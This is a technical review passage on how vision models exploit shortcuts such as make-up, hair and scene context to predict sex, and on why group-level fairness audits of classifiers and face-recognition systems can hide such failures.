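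The most informative study of ordinary make-up uses images of eyes rather than whole faces. Researchers had reported predicting sex from iris texture with up to 97% accuracy. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) checked 3,000 near-infrared eye images, half of them women's, for visible mascara or eyeliner. They found it in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's.

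A network trained on all the eye images to predict gender was most accurate on women with eye make-up and least accurate on women without it. When the researchers included only women with make-up, accuracy on images of the whole eye rose to 88%. The average brightness of an image distinguished men from women with make-up more than 60% of the time, but was no better than guessing for men and women without make-up. Given only the outline of the area covered by eyelids and lashes, without the iris, the network was still right about 60% of the time. When training and testing used different people, the best method using iris texture reached 66% accuracy, some of which may still have come from mascara. *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (2018) followed up with a new dataset for studying eye cosmetics.

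This is close to a textbook shortcut. Make-up helped the model on the women who wore it, at the expense of those who didn't.

The evidence for make-up as a cue doesn't show how it ranks against hair. On a few edited faces in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), hair length outweighed make-up in the FairFace gender model. The importance of lip colour may also vary between models. When Jaiswal and colleagues converted their photographs to greyscale, which removes the redness of lipstick, the five systems they tested stayed about as accurate. Dark lipstick still stands out in greyscale, though, so this doesn't rule out make-up as a cue.

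### Cues outside the face

Photographs of whole scenes offer many more cues. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how well a network could predict sex from different parts of such photographs. They call a visible cue a "gender artifact" if it correlates with the sex label and a network can learn it. They used COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs, with sex labels based on captions or on how the person looked to annotators.

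For most of the tests, the researchers removed part of every image, trained a ResNet-50 on what was left and tested it on new images altered in the same way. They used simpler models when the input was just a list of objects or a few colour values. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher "female" score to a random image labelled female than to a random image labelled male, which is 50% for guessing.

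| What the model could see (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
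| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% |
| The position of the person's centre | 51.5% |

The OpenImages numbers were similar for average colour (59.1%) but lower for the list of objects (63.3%) and for the background with a rectangle over the person (about 63%).

Meister and colleagues found explanations for many of these results. Men were often photographed in motion, from a distance, on grassy sports fields. Women were more often standing still and close to the camera, and took up 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for men. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were the objects most associated with men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears those most associated with women. The model still reached 66.8% from 30 objects chosen at random out of 80, so it did not depend on a few stereotyped objects.

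Some of these patterns are specific to one collection. A network trained on the backgrounds of COCO images, with a rectangle covering each person, reached 70.7% on new COCO images but only 60.7% on OpenImages. The lower figure is still better than chance, so some of what the network had learned applied to both collections.

The table shows what information the photographs contain, but a network trained on complete photographs doesn't have to use all of it. Removing the background lowered the score by less than one point, which suggests that a model doesn't need the scene much when the person is visible. Meister and colleagues also noticed this in individual images, where models given the person were more confident about women playing tennis and men in close-up. This weakens one of their broader claims, that "gender" predictions are nearly incoherent because they could rest on almost anything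 in the picture. The claim applies better when the person is small, blurred or partly hidden.

### Whether developers can remove the cues

Some developers try to prevent bias by removing signs of sex from images before training, for example by covering the person or training a second network to erase those signs. Meister and colleagues argue that this is largely infeasible. A network can still predict sex from the background when the person is covered. Covering everything that correlates with sex would remove information the model needs for its task, such as recognising a skateboard.

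As a test, they ran an existing erasing method on COCO. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background and 23.2% belonged to the person, which they present as evidence that the method mostly removes the wrong things. This split is weak evidence, because the background makes up most of a typical image and erasing pixels at random would also take most of them from there. If people fill roughly 15% of an image, the method removed person pixels at a higher rate than background pixels. Stronger evidence against the method is that it erased about a fifth of all background pixels, including parts of objects that the model might have to recognise.

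Defenders of cue removal can reply that the aim is to make the final model's answers depend less on sex, which is possible even if another network could still recover sex from the edited picture. One captioning method that Meister and colleagues discuss trains the model to assign similar probabilities to words like "man" and "woman" when the person is covered, without trying to make the background neutral. This can work even in a dataset full of correlated cues, because it targets the model's use of them.

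This is a good reply to the claim that removal is futile, but developers still have to know which cues the model uses. Li and colleagues' experiments with two shortcuts showed that suppressing one can make a model worse when the other is misleading. Meister and colleagues instead recommend tracking sex explicitly, for instance by training separate classifiers for different groups, and comparing results by type of scene as well as by group. They also accept that not every cue is harmful and that developers should decide which ones are acceptable for a given task.

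### Ethnicity

The evidence is weaker for ethnicity than for sex. The studies below describe how groups differ in photographs, or how well a model can predict where people come from. None tested whether adding a headscarf, turban or glasses to a face, or changing its hairstyle, changed the predicted ethnicity.

Researchers still use software to predict ethnicity from faces. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of online platforms, inferred drivers' ethnicity from their names and then used facial recognition to correct the result. The software moved 2.5% of drivers with French names and 5% of those with Arabic names into the sub-Saharan African group. The correction raised the share of minority drivers in the sample from 11% to 14%. If the software relied on hairstyle or lighting, some of the drivers it moved would be in the wrong group.

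In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) give the most detailed comparison of appearance. They trained a network to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart. They collected 39,883 faces from the Twitter profiles of people who followed a well-known person from one of the three countries and wrote in that country's language. The network was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 39% for people on a quiz website.

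They then ran 40 other classifiers, trained on CelebA, to see how the groups differed. Fringes were most common among the Japanese and least common among the Chinese. The Japanese also smiled the most, the Chinese were most likely to have bushy eyebrows, and the Koreans were most likely to have black hair. In all three countries, men were about twice as likely as women to wear glasses, so glasses are a possible cue for sex as well.

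Fringes and smiles are obvious candidates for shortcuts because people can change either in a moment, but Wang and colleagues never tested whether the network used them. The differences are also uncertain, since the attribute classifiers were trained on photographs of celebrities and some were wrong about a fifth of the time or more. The network may also have picked up other differences between the sets of pictures. Followers of a Chinese technology investor and of a Japanese prime minister may differ in age, occupation and the kind of profile photograph they like, and the study cannot separate these differences from nationality.

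The same problem arises in Jaiswal and colleagues' study of cricketers. To show how easily such systems can be misused, they trained an open-source face model to predict a player's country. The better of their two versions was right 87.9% of the time for players from the four countries they class as the Global North and 90.6% for those from the Global South. Players from one country may share a photographer, a backdrop or a style of cap, and the study does not test whether the model used these.

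When the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, accuracy fell by less than two points for the first group and by ten for the second. They describe greyscale as a way of removing skin tone, but Muthukumar and colleagues had found that light and dark skin differ mainly in brightness, which greyscale keeps. The test therefore gives some evidence about the effect of colour but little about skin tone. When the researchers added a face mask to each picture, accuracy fell by about 16 points for the first group and 30 for the second. A mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw, so these losses may simply reflect missing information about the face.

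There is one indirect finding on headscarves. *FACET* (2023), which introduced a dataset for testing vision models, cites earlier work in which a model predicted "hijab" far more often for people with lighter-looking skin in the UTKFace dataset. This could mean that the model used skin tone as a sign of a headscarf, or that more of the lighter-skinned people in the dataset wore one. The model was also predicting clothing from appearance, so the result does not show whether a headscarf changes a predicted ethnicity. The finding led *FACET* to label headscarves in its own images, along with hats, eyewear, facial hair and hair type, so that auditors can at least compare a model's results for people with and without them.

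## How accuracy by group hides a shortcut

Without labels for headscarves or hair length, an auditor can compare accuracy only across demographic groups. A model can be equally accurate for those groups and still misclassify most of the people whose appearance doesn't fit the pattern in its training data.

### When the test set repeats the training pattern

The model from the two-cue example always answers by hair length. If its test set resembles its training set, 95% of the women and 95% of the men have the hair length typical of their sex. With 5,000 people in each group, the model classifies 4,750 women and 4,750 men correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero.

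Equalised odds applies between ethnic groups here but not between women and men, because sex is also the task label and no men have the true label "female". If hair length follows the same pattern in every ethnic group, the model labels 95% of the women and 5% of the men in each group "female", which satisfies equalised odds exactly.

Now suppose the auditor selects new test images so that half of each sex has long hair and half has short hair.

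| Test set | Hair rule, women | Hair rule, men | Face rule, women | Face rule, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hair pattern as in training | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Hair length balanced within each sex | 50% | 50% | 85% | 85% |

The hair rule's accuracy falls to 50% on the second test set, no better than guessing. It had looked like the better rule only because the original test set had the same correlation as the training data, so the shortcut worked for 95% of the people in it. But the accuracy gap between women and men is zero on both test sets. To find the shortcut, an auditor has to look at the fall in accuracy or compare accuracy for short-haired and long-haired women.

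A little algebra shows why. Write q for the share of conflicting cases in a group, t for the model's accuracy on typical cases and c for its accuracy on conflicting ones:

accuracy in a group = (1 − q) × t + q × c

If t and c are the same in groups a and b, the gap between the groups is:

accuracy in a − accuracy in b = (q in b − q in a) × (t − c)

*Example: if t is 100% and c is 0%, two groups with 5% conflicting cases each have no gap, while groups with 5% and 15% have a gap of 10 percentage points.*

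A model that relies on a shortcut has accuracy t on cases where the shortcut gives the right answer and accuracy c on conflicting cases, where it gives the wrong one. The difference t − c measures how much less accurate the model is on conflicting cases. If t and c are the same in two groups, the accuracy gap between the groups is t − c multiplied by the difference in how common conflicting cases are. Even a model that gets every conflicting case wrong therefore shows no gap if those cases are equally common in both groups.

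The same shortcut does produce an accuracy gap when the cue is more common in one group than another. Suppose 70% of the women in one ethnic group and 45% of those in another have short hair. A classifier that recognizes women only by long hair will correctly classify 30% of the women in the first group and 55% in the second, a gap of 25 points.

Waterbirds shows how much a test set's composition matters for a real network. Sagawa and colleagues put each kind of bird on land and water backgrounds equally often in the test set, partly because the mismatched groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They could do this because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves, but they could not produce more photographs of blond men for CelebA.

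*Model Patching* (2020) reports how accurate a network with standard training is on each of the four groups: 98.9% for land birds on land, 75.1% for land birds on water, 95.0% for water birds on water and 72.7% for water birds on land. On the balanced test set, the average is 86.3%. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each group. Weighted by those numbers, the same four accuracies would average 96.8%, which is more than ten points higher and would hide that much of the network's weakness.

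### The CelebA classifier, audited by sex

Comparing accuracy for women and men is misleading for hair colour in CelebA, because the people the model fails belong to the group with the higher accuracy. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to tell blond from other hair and averaged the results of ten. The networks misclassified 2.37% of the men and 7.15% of the women, so a developer who wanted to close this gap would start with the women.

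Hooker and colleagues also report the error rates for blond and non-blond people of each sex. Combining these rates with the test-set counts in *ExMap* gives the following table.

| Group | Photographs | Misclassified (rounded) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 7,715 | 183 | 2.37% |
| All women | 12,247 | 876 | 7.15% |
| Blond men | 180 | 113 | 62.65% |
| Other men | 7,535 | 70 | 0.93% |
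| Blond women | 2,480 | 473 | 19.09% |
| Other women | 9,767 | 402 | 4.12% |

The networks missed almost two thirds of the blond men, but only 2.3% of the men are blond. Even if the networks had missed all 180 blond men, the error rate for men would have been 3.2%, less than half the rate for women.

Equalised odds reveals the failure because it compares people who have the same true label. The networks recognised 81% of blond women and 37% of blond men. Demographic parity misses the failure because it compares only how often the networks answered "blond" for each group. They gave that answer for 19.7% of the women and 1.8% of the men, and a perfect classifier would have shown the same 17.9-point difference on these photographs.

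Crossing the label with an attribute exposes a shortcut only if the auditor chooses the right attribute. Hooker and colleagues also compared people labelled young with everyone else, and found that the networks missed 21.35% of the blond people in one group and 24.47% in the other. An auditor who had crossed hair colour with age instead of sex would have found a difference of about three percentage points.

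Other networks, including Sagawa and colleagues' larger one, fail in the same way. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) describes a third network, which classified hair into several colours. Men were among the groups with the highest accuracy, yet the network was far less likely to recognise blond hair on men and more likely to mislabel their hair as grey.

The same shortcut can also lower accuracy for women. *Model Patching* removed many of the non-blond women from CelebA, so that most of the remaining non-blond people were men. A network with standard training then classified hair colour correctly for 98.1% of blond women but only 81.1% of non-blond women, and for 98.1% of non-blond men but only 60.0% of blond men. In the full dataset, non-blond women are the largest group, so training includes many examples that contradict the rule that women are blond.

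Average accuracy can also hide the effects of changes that developers make after an audit. They often prune a network to fit it on a phone, deleting most of its weights. When Hooker and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of non-blond men classified as blond rose by half, while the share for women rose by 6%. For men not labelled young, the share doubled. The original rates for men were only about 1%, so there were few extra mistakes, but they fell mainly on groups that are rare among blond people in the training data.

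### Fairness gerrymandering

The same concealment can occur with two demographic attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a classifier that gives the positive answer to black men and white women and to nobody else. In a population with equal numbers of all four groups, the share of positive answers is:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
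|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then black people with white people, can find perfect demographic parity both times even if the classifier treats the four combinations of race and sex unequally. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. It can happen by accident and without a shortcut, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

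*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, calls such violations pervasive, even in models that developers have corrected for bias on single attributes. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives a reason to be cautious about how often they happen. In US census data, corrections that narrowed a gap by race or sex also made some result for combined race-and-sex groups worse in 69.9% of cases. But the same pattern appeared in 55.0% of comparisons between two runs of an uncorrected model that differed only in their random seed. Nearly all of the difference between these rates came from one correction method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group and mostly lowered accuracy for everyone.

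The obvious remedy is to check every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give 262,144. Nor can an auditor demand equal results for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model fails completely on the subgroup consisting of the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can describe, and weight each disparity by the size of the subgroup:

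(share of people in the subgroup) × |positive rate in the subgroup − positive rate overall| ≤ γ

*Example: with γ = 0.005, a subgroup containing 1% of people may differ from the overall rate by up to 50 points, while a subgroup containing half of them may differ by only 1 point.*

Here γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. The weighting keeps a model from failing because of chance results in tiny subgroups, but it also makes the test less strict for rare groups such as blond men.

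Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup that violates this condition is as hard as the known problem of learning a simple rule that predicts a label better than chance when no simple rule predicts it perfectly. In an audit, the rule describes a subgroup and the label is the classifier's decision. No fast method is likely to solve every instance of this problem, but ordinary learning algorithms often solve it in practice. The researchers used such algorithms to audit a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

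The subgroups in this method are combinations of protected attributes that the auditor has listed. The auditor may not know what other features the classifier uses. If hair length is not on the list, the search can find a subgroup of short-haired women only if some combination of race, age and other listed attributes happens to pick them out. For this reason, Aslam and colleagues add image conditions and facial accessories to the list.

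### Hidden stratification

Sometimes the people a model fails differ from the people it serves well in a property that nobody has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification, where a class contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform differently.

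The main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases the network had missed were pneumothoraces without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
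|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on those cases. If the researchers compared both kinds of case with the same negative images, an 80% share should give an overall AUC of 0.91, so the figures may come from slightly different sets. The network's pneumothorax predictions were correct 90% of the time for images with drains and 60% of the time for images without.

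The network did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. These patients most needed a diagnosis, since those with a drain were already being treated. Comparing its accuracy for women and men, or for old and young patients, would reveal this failure only to the extent that one group had drains more often than the other.

A model can do worse on a hidden stratum without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see and cervical fractures are less common in the training data, which is enough to explain those differences. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, and the model missed about four of them.

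One remedy is to have an expert define and label the important subsets before testing, but this only covers subsets the expert thinks of. Another is to have an expert review the model's mistakes, which is how the researchers found the chest drains, but the expert has to notice the pattern and may overlook a rare one. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing test images by attributes in patient records cannot reveal failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded.

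### Missing and mistaken demographic labels

Auditors often lack demographic labels. Hooker and colleagues cite the cost of collecting them and privacy concerns. Tomar adds that records can be inconsistent and that labels may be missing more often for some groups than others. If people with an unusual appearance are less likely to state their sex or ethnicity, excluding people without labels removes many of the cases where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer.

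Tomar also measured how missing demographic labels affect an audit that recommends one of five training methods. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, although the reruns also drew different samples of people. This suggests that such recommendations are unstable even when no labels are missing. Auditors may still need demographic labels, because Tomar hid them only from the training methods and used the complete set to measure the results.

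A related label can sometimes replace a missing one, at least in training. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, in place of the sex labels. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with sex labels and 37.8% for standard training. Having the right label for only some images was less useful. Lokhande and colleagues found that group DRO with partial sex labels did about as badly on blond men as standard training, which reached 45% accuracy. With complete labels, group DRO reached 80%.

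Labels can also be wrong. Suppose that an audit compares two groups of equal size, and that a share e of the people in each has the other group's label. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, they blur the comparison:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

*Example: if 20% of the group labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.*

Labels can be more misleading when annotators use the same shortcut as the model. Suppose annotators label 50 of the 250 short-haired women in the two-cue test set as men. The model makes the same mistake, so these 50 answers count as correct, and its measured errors fall from 500 to 450. If the annotators had judged everyone by hair, the model would score 100%.

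An accurate label can also be misread. CelebA labels some people as having pale skin, but *Measure Twice, Cut Once* notes that people without the label don't necessarily have dark skin. The unlabeled group includes everyone with dark skin but also other people, so comparing the two groups gives only a diluted estimate of how the model treats dark-skinned people.

### Three readings of a clean result

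*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) distinguishes three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity. There may be none, the auditor may have tested the wrong features, or a subgroup may have been too small for a disparity to show. The printed result looks the same in all three cases.

To find out when this happens, the researchers needed data with known right answers, so they generated artificial patient records for 16 diseases, with 15 attributes such as age, race, income and insurance, and built disparities into some of them. The results concern the audit procedure, not any real group of patients, and the records contain no images.

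Part of the audit by Roy and colleagues tests whether a disparity comes from proxies. It replaces a disadvantaged group's values for certain features with those of a reference group and measures how much the model's predictions change. When the researchers chose the right features, the audit identified the cause in all 144 test cases. They then gave it unrelated features in 48 runs where the model relied on a proxy. The audit found no material disparity in 36 of those runs and attributed the disparity to faulty labels in the other 12. An auditor of a face classifier would make the same mistake by testing glasses and backgrounds when the model relies on hair. The researchers recommend choosing the features before the audit, justifying the choice, and publishing the list with the result.

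For the problem of small groups, they calculate the smallest gap that an audit could reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

*Example: with p = 0.3 and n = 30, the result is 2.80 × √(0.42 / 30) = 0.33, or 33 percentage points.*

Here n is the number of people in the smallest group who have the disease, and p is an assumed rate, set at 30%. The factor 2.80 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The gap is the equalised odds difference, which compares groups on the share of sick people the model flags and on the share of healthy people it flags, and takes the larger difference.

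The average gap between age groups was 11 points, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest detectable gap, calculated by formula, was about 33 points, so the lack of significance is no evidence that the model treated age groups equally. However, the formula can be too pessimistic, because the gaps for income and neighbourhood deprivation were also below its limit, yet they were significant for all 16 diseases.

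The same formula, applied to faces, shows that dividing people into finer groups makes gaps harder to detect. The 180 blond men in the CelebA test set are enough to detect a gap of about 14 points, far smaller than the actual gap between them and blond women. But a test set of 500 women, 5% of them with short hair, has only 25 short-haired women, which raises the smallest detectable gap to 36 points. The formula assumes two groups of the same size, and comparing the 25 with a very large group would lower this limit to about 26 points. A 17-point gap, like the one Muthukumar and colleagues found between short-haired and long-haired dark-skinned women, could easily go undetected.

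The largest gap in Roy and colleagues' data, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest of these groups had about three people with the disease. The researchers had not planned a test for such small groups and did not count the gap as a finding.

### What a gap between groups shows

A gap doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The gap between women and men in the CelebA audit, for example, comes partly from the mix of cases. The networks had more trouble with blond people of either sex, and 20% of the women were blond, compared with 2.3% of the men. If the women had included the same share of blond people as the men, their error rate would have been:

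0.023 × 19.09% + 0.977 × 4.12% = 4.5%

This is well below the actual 7.15%, so the difference in hair colour accounts for more than half of the gap. If half of the people of each sex in the CelebA test set were blond, the error rate would be 31.8% for men and 11.6% for women, and the ranking would reverse. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy for chest X-rays, which is to use the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group.

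The images may also differ between groups. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* reports that, on average, hair covers a much larger part of the face in photographs of women than in those of men. A model may therefore have less visible face to use when the subject is a woman. Errors in the task labels can also produce an accuracy gap. If 4% of the labels for women and 1% of those for men are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be three points less accurate for women.

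Balancing a suspected cue can help separate these causes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did this for pneumothorax, which models had detected with different success in women and men. In X-rays with the natural distribution of chest drains, performance differed significantly between the sexes. When the drains were balanced, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. The change suggests that much of the gap came from a difference in how many women and men had drains, although a non-significant result doesn't show that the remaining gap was zero.

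A group comparison can still show that a model works worse for some people than for others, if the labels are sound and the groups are large enough. The error rates in Gender Shades gave buyers enough reason not to use those classifiers on the public, whether the cause was skin tone, hair or something else. Equal error rates would have shown only that a classifier worked equally well for the groups of members of parliament in the benchmark, with the hairstyles they had in those photos.

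## Hairstyles and official tests of face recognition

The products audited in *Gender Shades* guessed people's sex and did not identify anyone, though critics of face recognition often cite the audit. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object to confusing the two tasks in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit to it. Unlike a classifier, a recognition system compares photographs with one another, usually of people who were not in its training data.

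Face recognition also tends to work less well for women, and hair turns out to account for a good part of the difference.

### From similarity scores to errors

A face recognition program, or matcher, compares two photographs in four steps:

1. Find the face in each photograph and crop the picture around it.
2. Turn each face into a list of numbers with a neural network. ArcFace, an open-source matcher that appears in all the studies below, uses 512 numbers.
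3. Compare the two lists and compute a similarity score.
4. Answer "same person" if the score reaches a fixed threshold, and "different people" if it doesn't.

The program can make two kinds of error. In a false match, photographs of two different people reach the threshold. In a false non-match, two photographs of one person fall short of it.

false match rate = P(score ≥ threshold | different people)

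false non-match rate = P(score < threshold | same person)

*Example: if 3 of 100,000 pairs of strangers reach the threshold, the false match rate is 0.003%. If 2 of 100 pairs showing one person fall short, the false non-match rate is 2%.*

Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Which error matters more depends on the use. At a border gate, a false non-match delays a traveller, who can usually try again, while a false match lets an impostor through. When officials search a database for visa fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation or deportation.

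Operators almost always use one threshold for everyone, so a modest shift in one group's scores can greatly change its error rates. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested ArcFace on three collections of photographs taken under controlled conditions. At the threshold where men had one false match in 100,000 comparisons, women had about one in 10,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of just over half a standard deviation would produce this tenfold difference.

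### How hair, beards and make-up move the scores

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* shows these shifts in MORPH, a collection of about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of 26,000 black and white people. The researchers used software to sort the photographs by baldness, facial hair and how much of the cropped picture hair filled. They then compared ArcFace's scores for different kinds of photograph pairs.

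Photographs of two different men scored lower, on average, if only one of them was bald. Pairs with one bearded and one clean-shaven face also scored lower, whether they showed two different men or the same man. For white women, the researchers compared pictures in which hair filled less than 25% of the crop with pictures in which it filled more than 50%. Pairs with one of each scored lower than pairs of the same kind. Two photographs of the same woman scored higher when both showed little hair than when both showed a lot.

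A difference in hair therefore makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. This reduces men's false matches. The software found facial hair in 70% of the white men's photographs, so about 42% of random pairs would combine a bearded face with a clean-shaven one. Women have no such source of variety. *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition* (Kurz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises several later studies of facial hair, including a 2023 study by Haiyu Wu and others. A pair's score rises when the beards are similar in area and falls when they differ. The effect is stronger for large beards and for moustaches, which sit in the middle of the face.

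Hair can affect a score in two ways. It can hide part of the face, which leaves the matcher less to compare, or the matcher can treat the hair itself as a sign of identity. Relying on the hair itself would be a shortcut, because people can shave or grow it. The result for bald men suggests such a shortcut, since short hair on top of the head hides little of the face. But bald men are probably older than the others on average, and a difference in age could also lower the score.

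Make-up similarly affects both kinds of error. When Albiero and colleagues removed every photograph in which software detected make-up, similarity scores for two photographs of the same woman rose, presumably because fewer pairs combined a made-up face with a bare one. This reduced false non-matches. Scores for photographs of different women also rose, which increased false matches.

### The search for a cause

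About 27% of ArcFace's training images showed women. To test whether this kind of imbalance explained the difference between women's and men's scores, Albiero and colleagues trained two new networks in 2020 on equal numbers of women and men, with equal numbers of images. Women's same-person and different-person scores were still closer together than men's in all four collections they tested, although the difference between women and men narrowed in one.

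They also tested facial expression, the angle of the head and hair over the forehead. They measured accuracy as the number of standard deviations between each sex's same-person scores and its different-person scores. For the black people in MORPH, this was 10.3 for men and 8.7 for women, a difference of 1.6. When the test was restricted to neutral expressions, level heads or uncovered foreheads, the difference was still between 1.5 and 1.8. The researchers suspected that it came from the shape of women's and men's faces.

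A year later they had changed their minds about hair. Hair can cover more than the forehead, so in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the whole face was visible. Women's photographs showed less of it, partly because hair covered the ears and sides of the face and partly because women's faces are smaller on average. To even this out, the researchers blacked out everything beyond the area where at least 10% of the women's photographs showed face. They then matched each remaining photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man whose visible face covered the most similar set of pixels.

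They tested ArcFace, a matcher trained on equal numbers of women and men, and a commercial product. On MORPH, women's false non-match rate became equal to men's or slightly lower. On a collection of Asian celebrities, women still had the higher rate, but the gap was much smaller, and balancing make-up as well narrowed it further. Only the test photographs had changed. The balanced sets kept between 38% and 50% of the women's photographs in each collection, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual women.

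Women's false match rate stayed higher than men's. To explain this, the researchers grouped similar faces and found that women's faces merged into groups sooner than men's. They concluded that women's faces vary less and suggested facial shape as the reason. But they measured similarity using the numbers the matchers themselves use to represent faces, so this is mostly another way of saying that the matchers give pairs of women higher scores. For the Asian celebrities, the pattern slightly reversed with the matcher trained on sex-balanced data. If women's faces were simply more alike, the choice of matcher shouldn't matter that much.

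*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* offers another explanation for the false matches, which is men's beards and bald heads. The researchers removed all photographs of bald or bearded people. They then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose hair covered the most similar area, and kept the pair only if the area where both had hair was at least 80% of the area where either did. They measured the gap between the sexes by d-prime:

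d′ = |women's average score − men's average score| / √((women's variance + men's variance) / 2)

*Example: if the averages differ by 0.03 and both standard deviations are 0.06, d′ is 0.5.*

The table gives d-prime before and after balancing, for MORPH and for a smaller collection of white people from the University of Notre Dame.

| Matcher and photographs | Different people | Same person |
|---|---|---|
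| ArcFace, black people in MORPH | 0.509, then 0.129 | 0.283, then 0.003 |
| ArcFace, white people in MORPH | 0.246, then 0.185 | 0.208, then 0.004 |
| ArcFace, Notre Dame | 0.224, then 0.061 | 0.228, then 0.000 |
| Sex-balanced training, black people in MORPH | 0.410, then 0.085 | 0.375, then 0.042 |
| Sex-balanced training, white people in MORPH | 0.287, then 0.113 | 0.260, then 0.028 |
| Sex-balanced training, Notre Dame | 0.204, then 0.023 | 0.261, then 0.091 |

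D-prime compares average scores, while false matches come from the extreme top end of the scores, so the researchers aren't quite right to treat the fall from 0.509 to 0.129 as a 75% reduction in the gap in false match rates. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the threshold gives men one false match in 100,000, black women would have about 8.6 times as many false matches as black men before balancing and 1.8 times as many after. For white women, the ratio would fall only from 2.9 to 2.3. Hair therefore seems to explain most of ArcFace's false match gap for black people but not for white people.

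The same-person results look even better but are less certain. The balanced set had 2,127 photographs of 1,564 black women, so at least 1,001 of them appeared only once and could not form a same-person pair. The researchers warn that some of these results may be unreliable. They also drew 1,000 random samples of the same size without balancing hair. The balanced same-person gaps were between 0.8 and 2.3 standard deviations below the average of the random samples, so chance could explain some of them. For pairs of different black people, the balanced gaps were at least 18 standard deviations below the average, which rules out chance.

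### Forty attributes at once

These studies all began with a suspicion about hair or make-up, whereas Kurz and colleagues used an algorithm to look for the features that matter. They used 3.3 million photographs of more than 9,000 people, labelled for 40 attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smiling. Many attributes occur together, as lipstick and earrings do, so the researchers repeatedly merged the most strongly correlated ones until they had 27 groups.

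The algorithm then adds one requirement at a time, such as "no glasses". It keeps only pairs in which both photographs meet all the requirements, measures the error rates for women and men, and builds on the requirements that bring the two rates closest together. It also favours combinations that keep many photographs and don't raise the overall error rate. The table shows false non-match rates for two matchers, with the threshold set for one false match in 1,000.

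| Matcher and photographs | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, all photographs | 6.84% | 7.84% |
| ArcFace, nobody corpulent or with black, blond or grey hair | 5.94% | 5.93% |
| FaceNet, all photographs | 33.32% | 42.68% |
| FaceNet, nobody corpulent or with grey hair, eyewear or a covered forehead | 40.92% | 40.96% |

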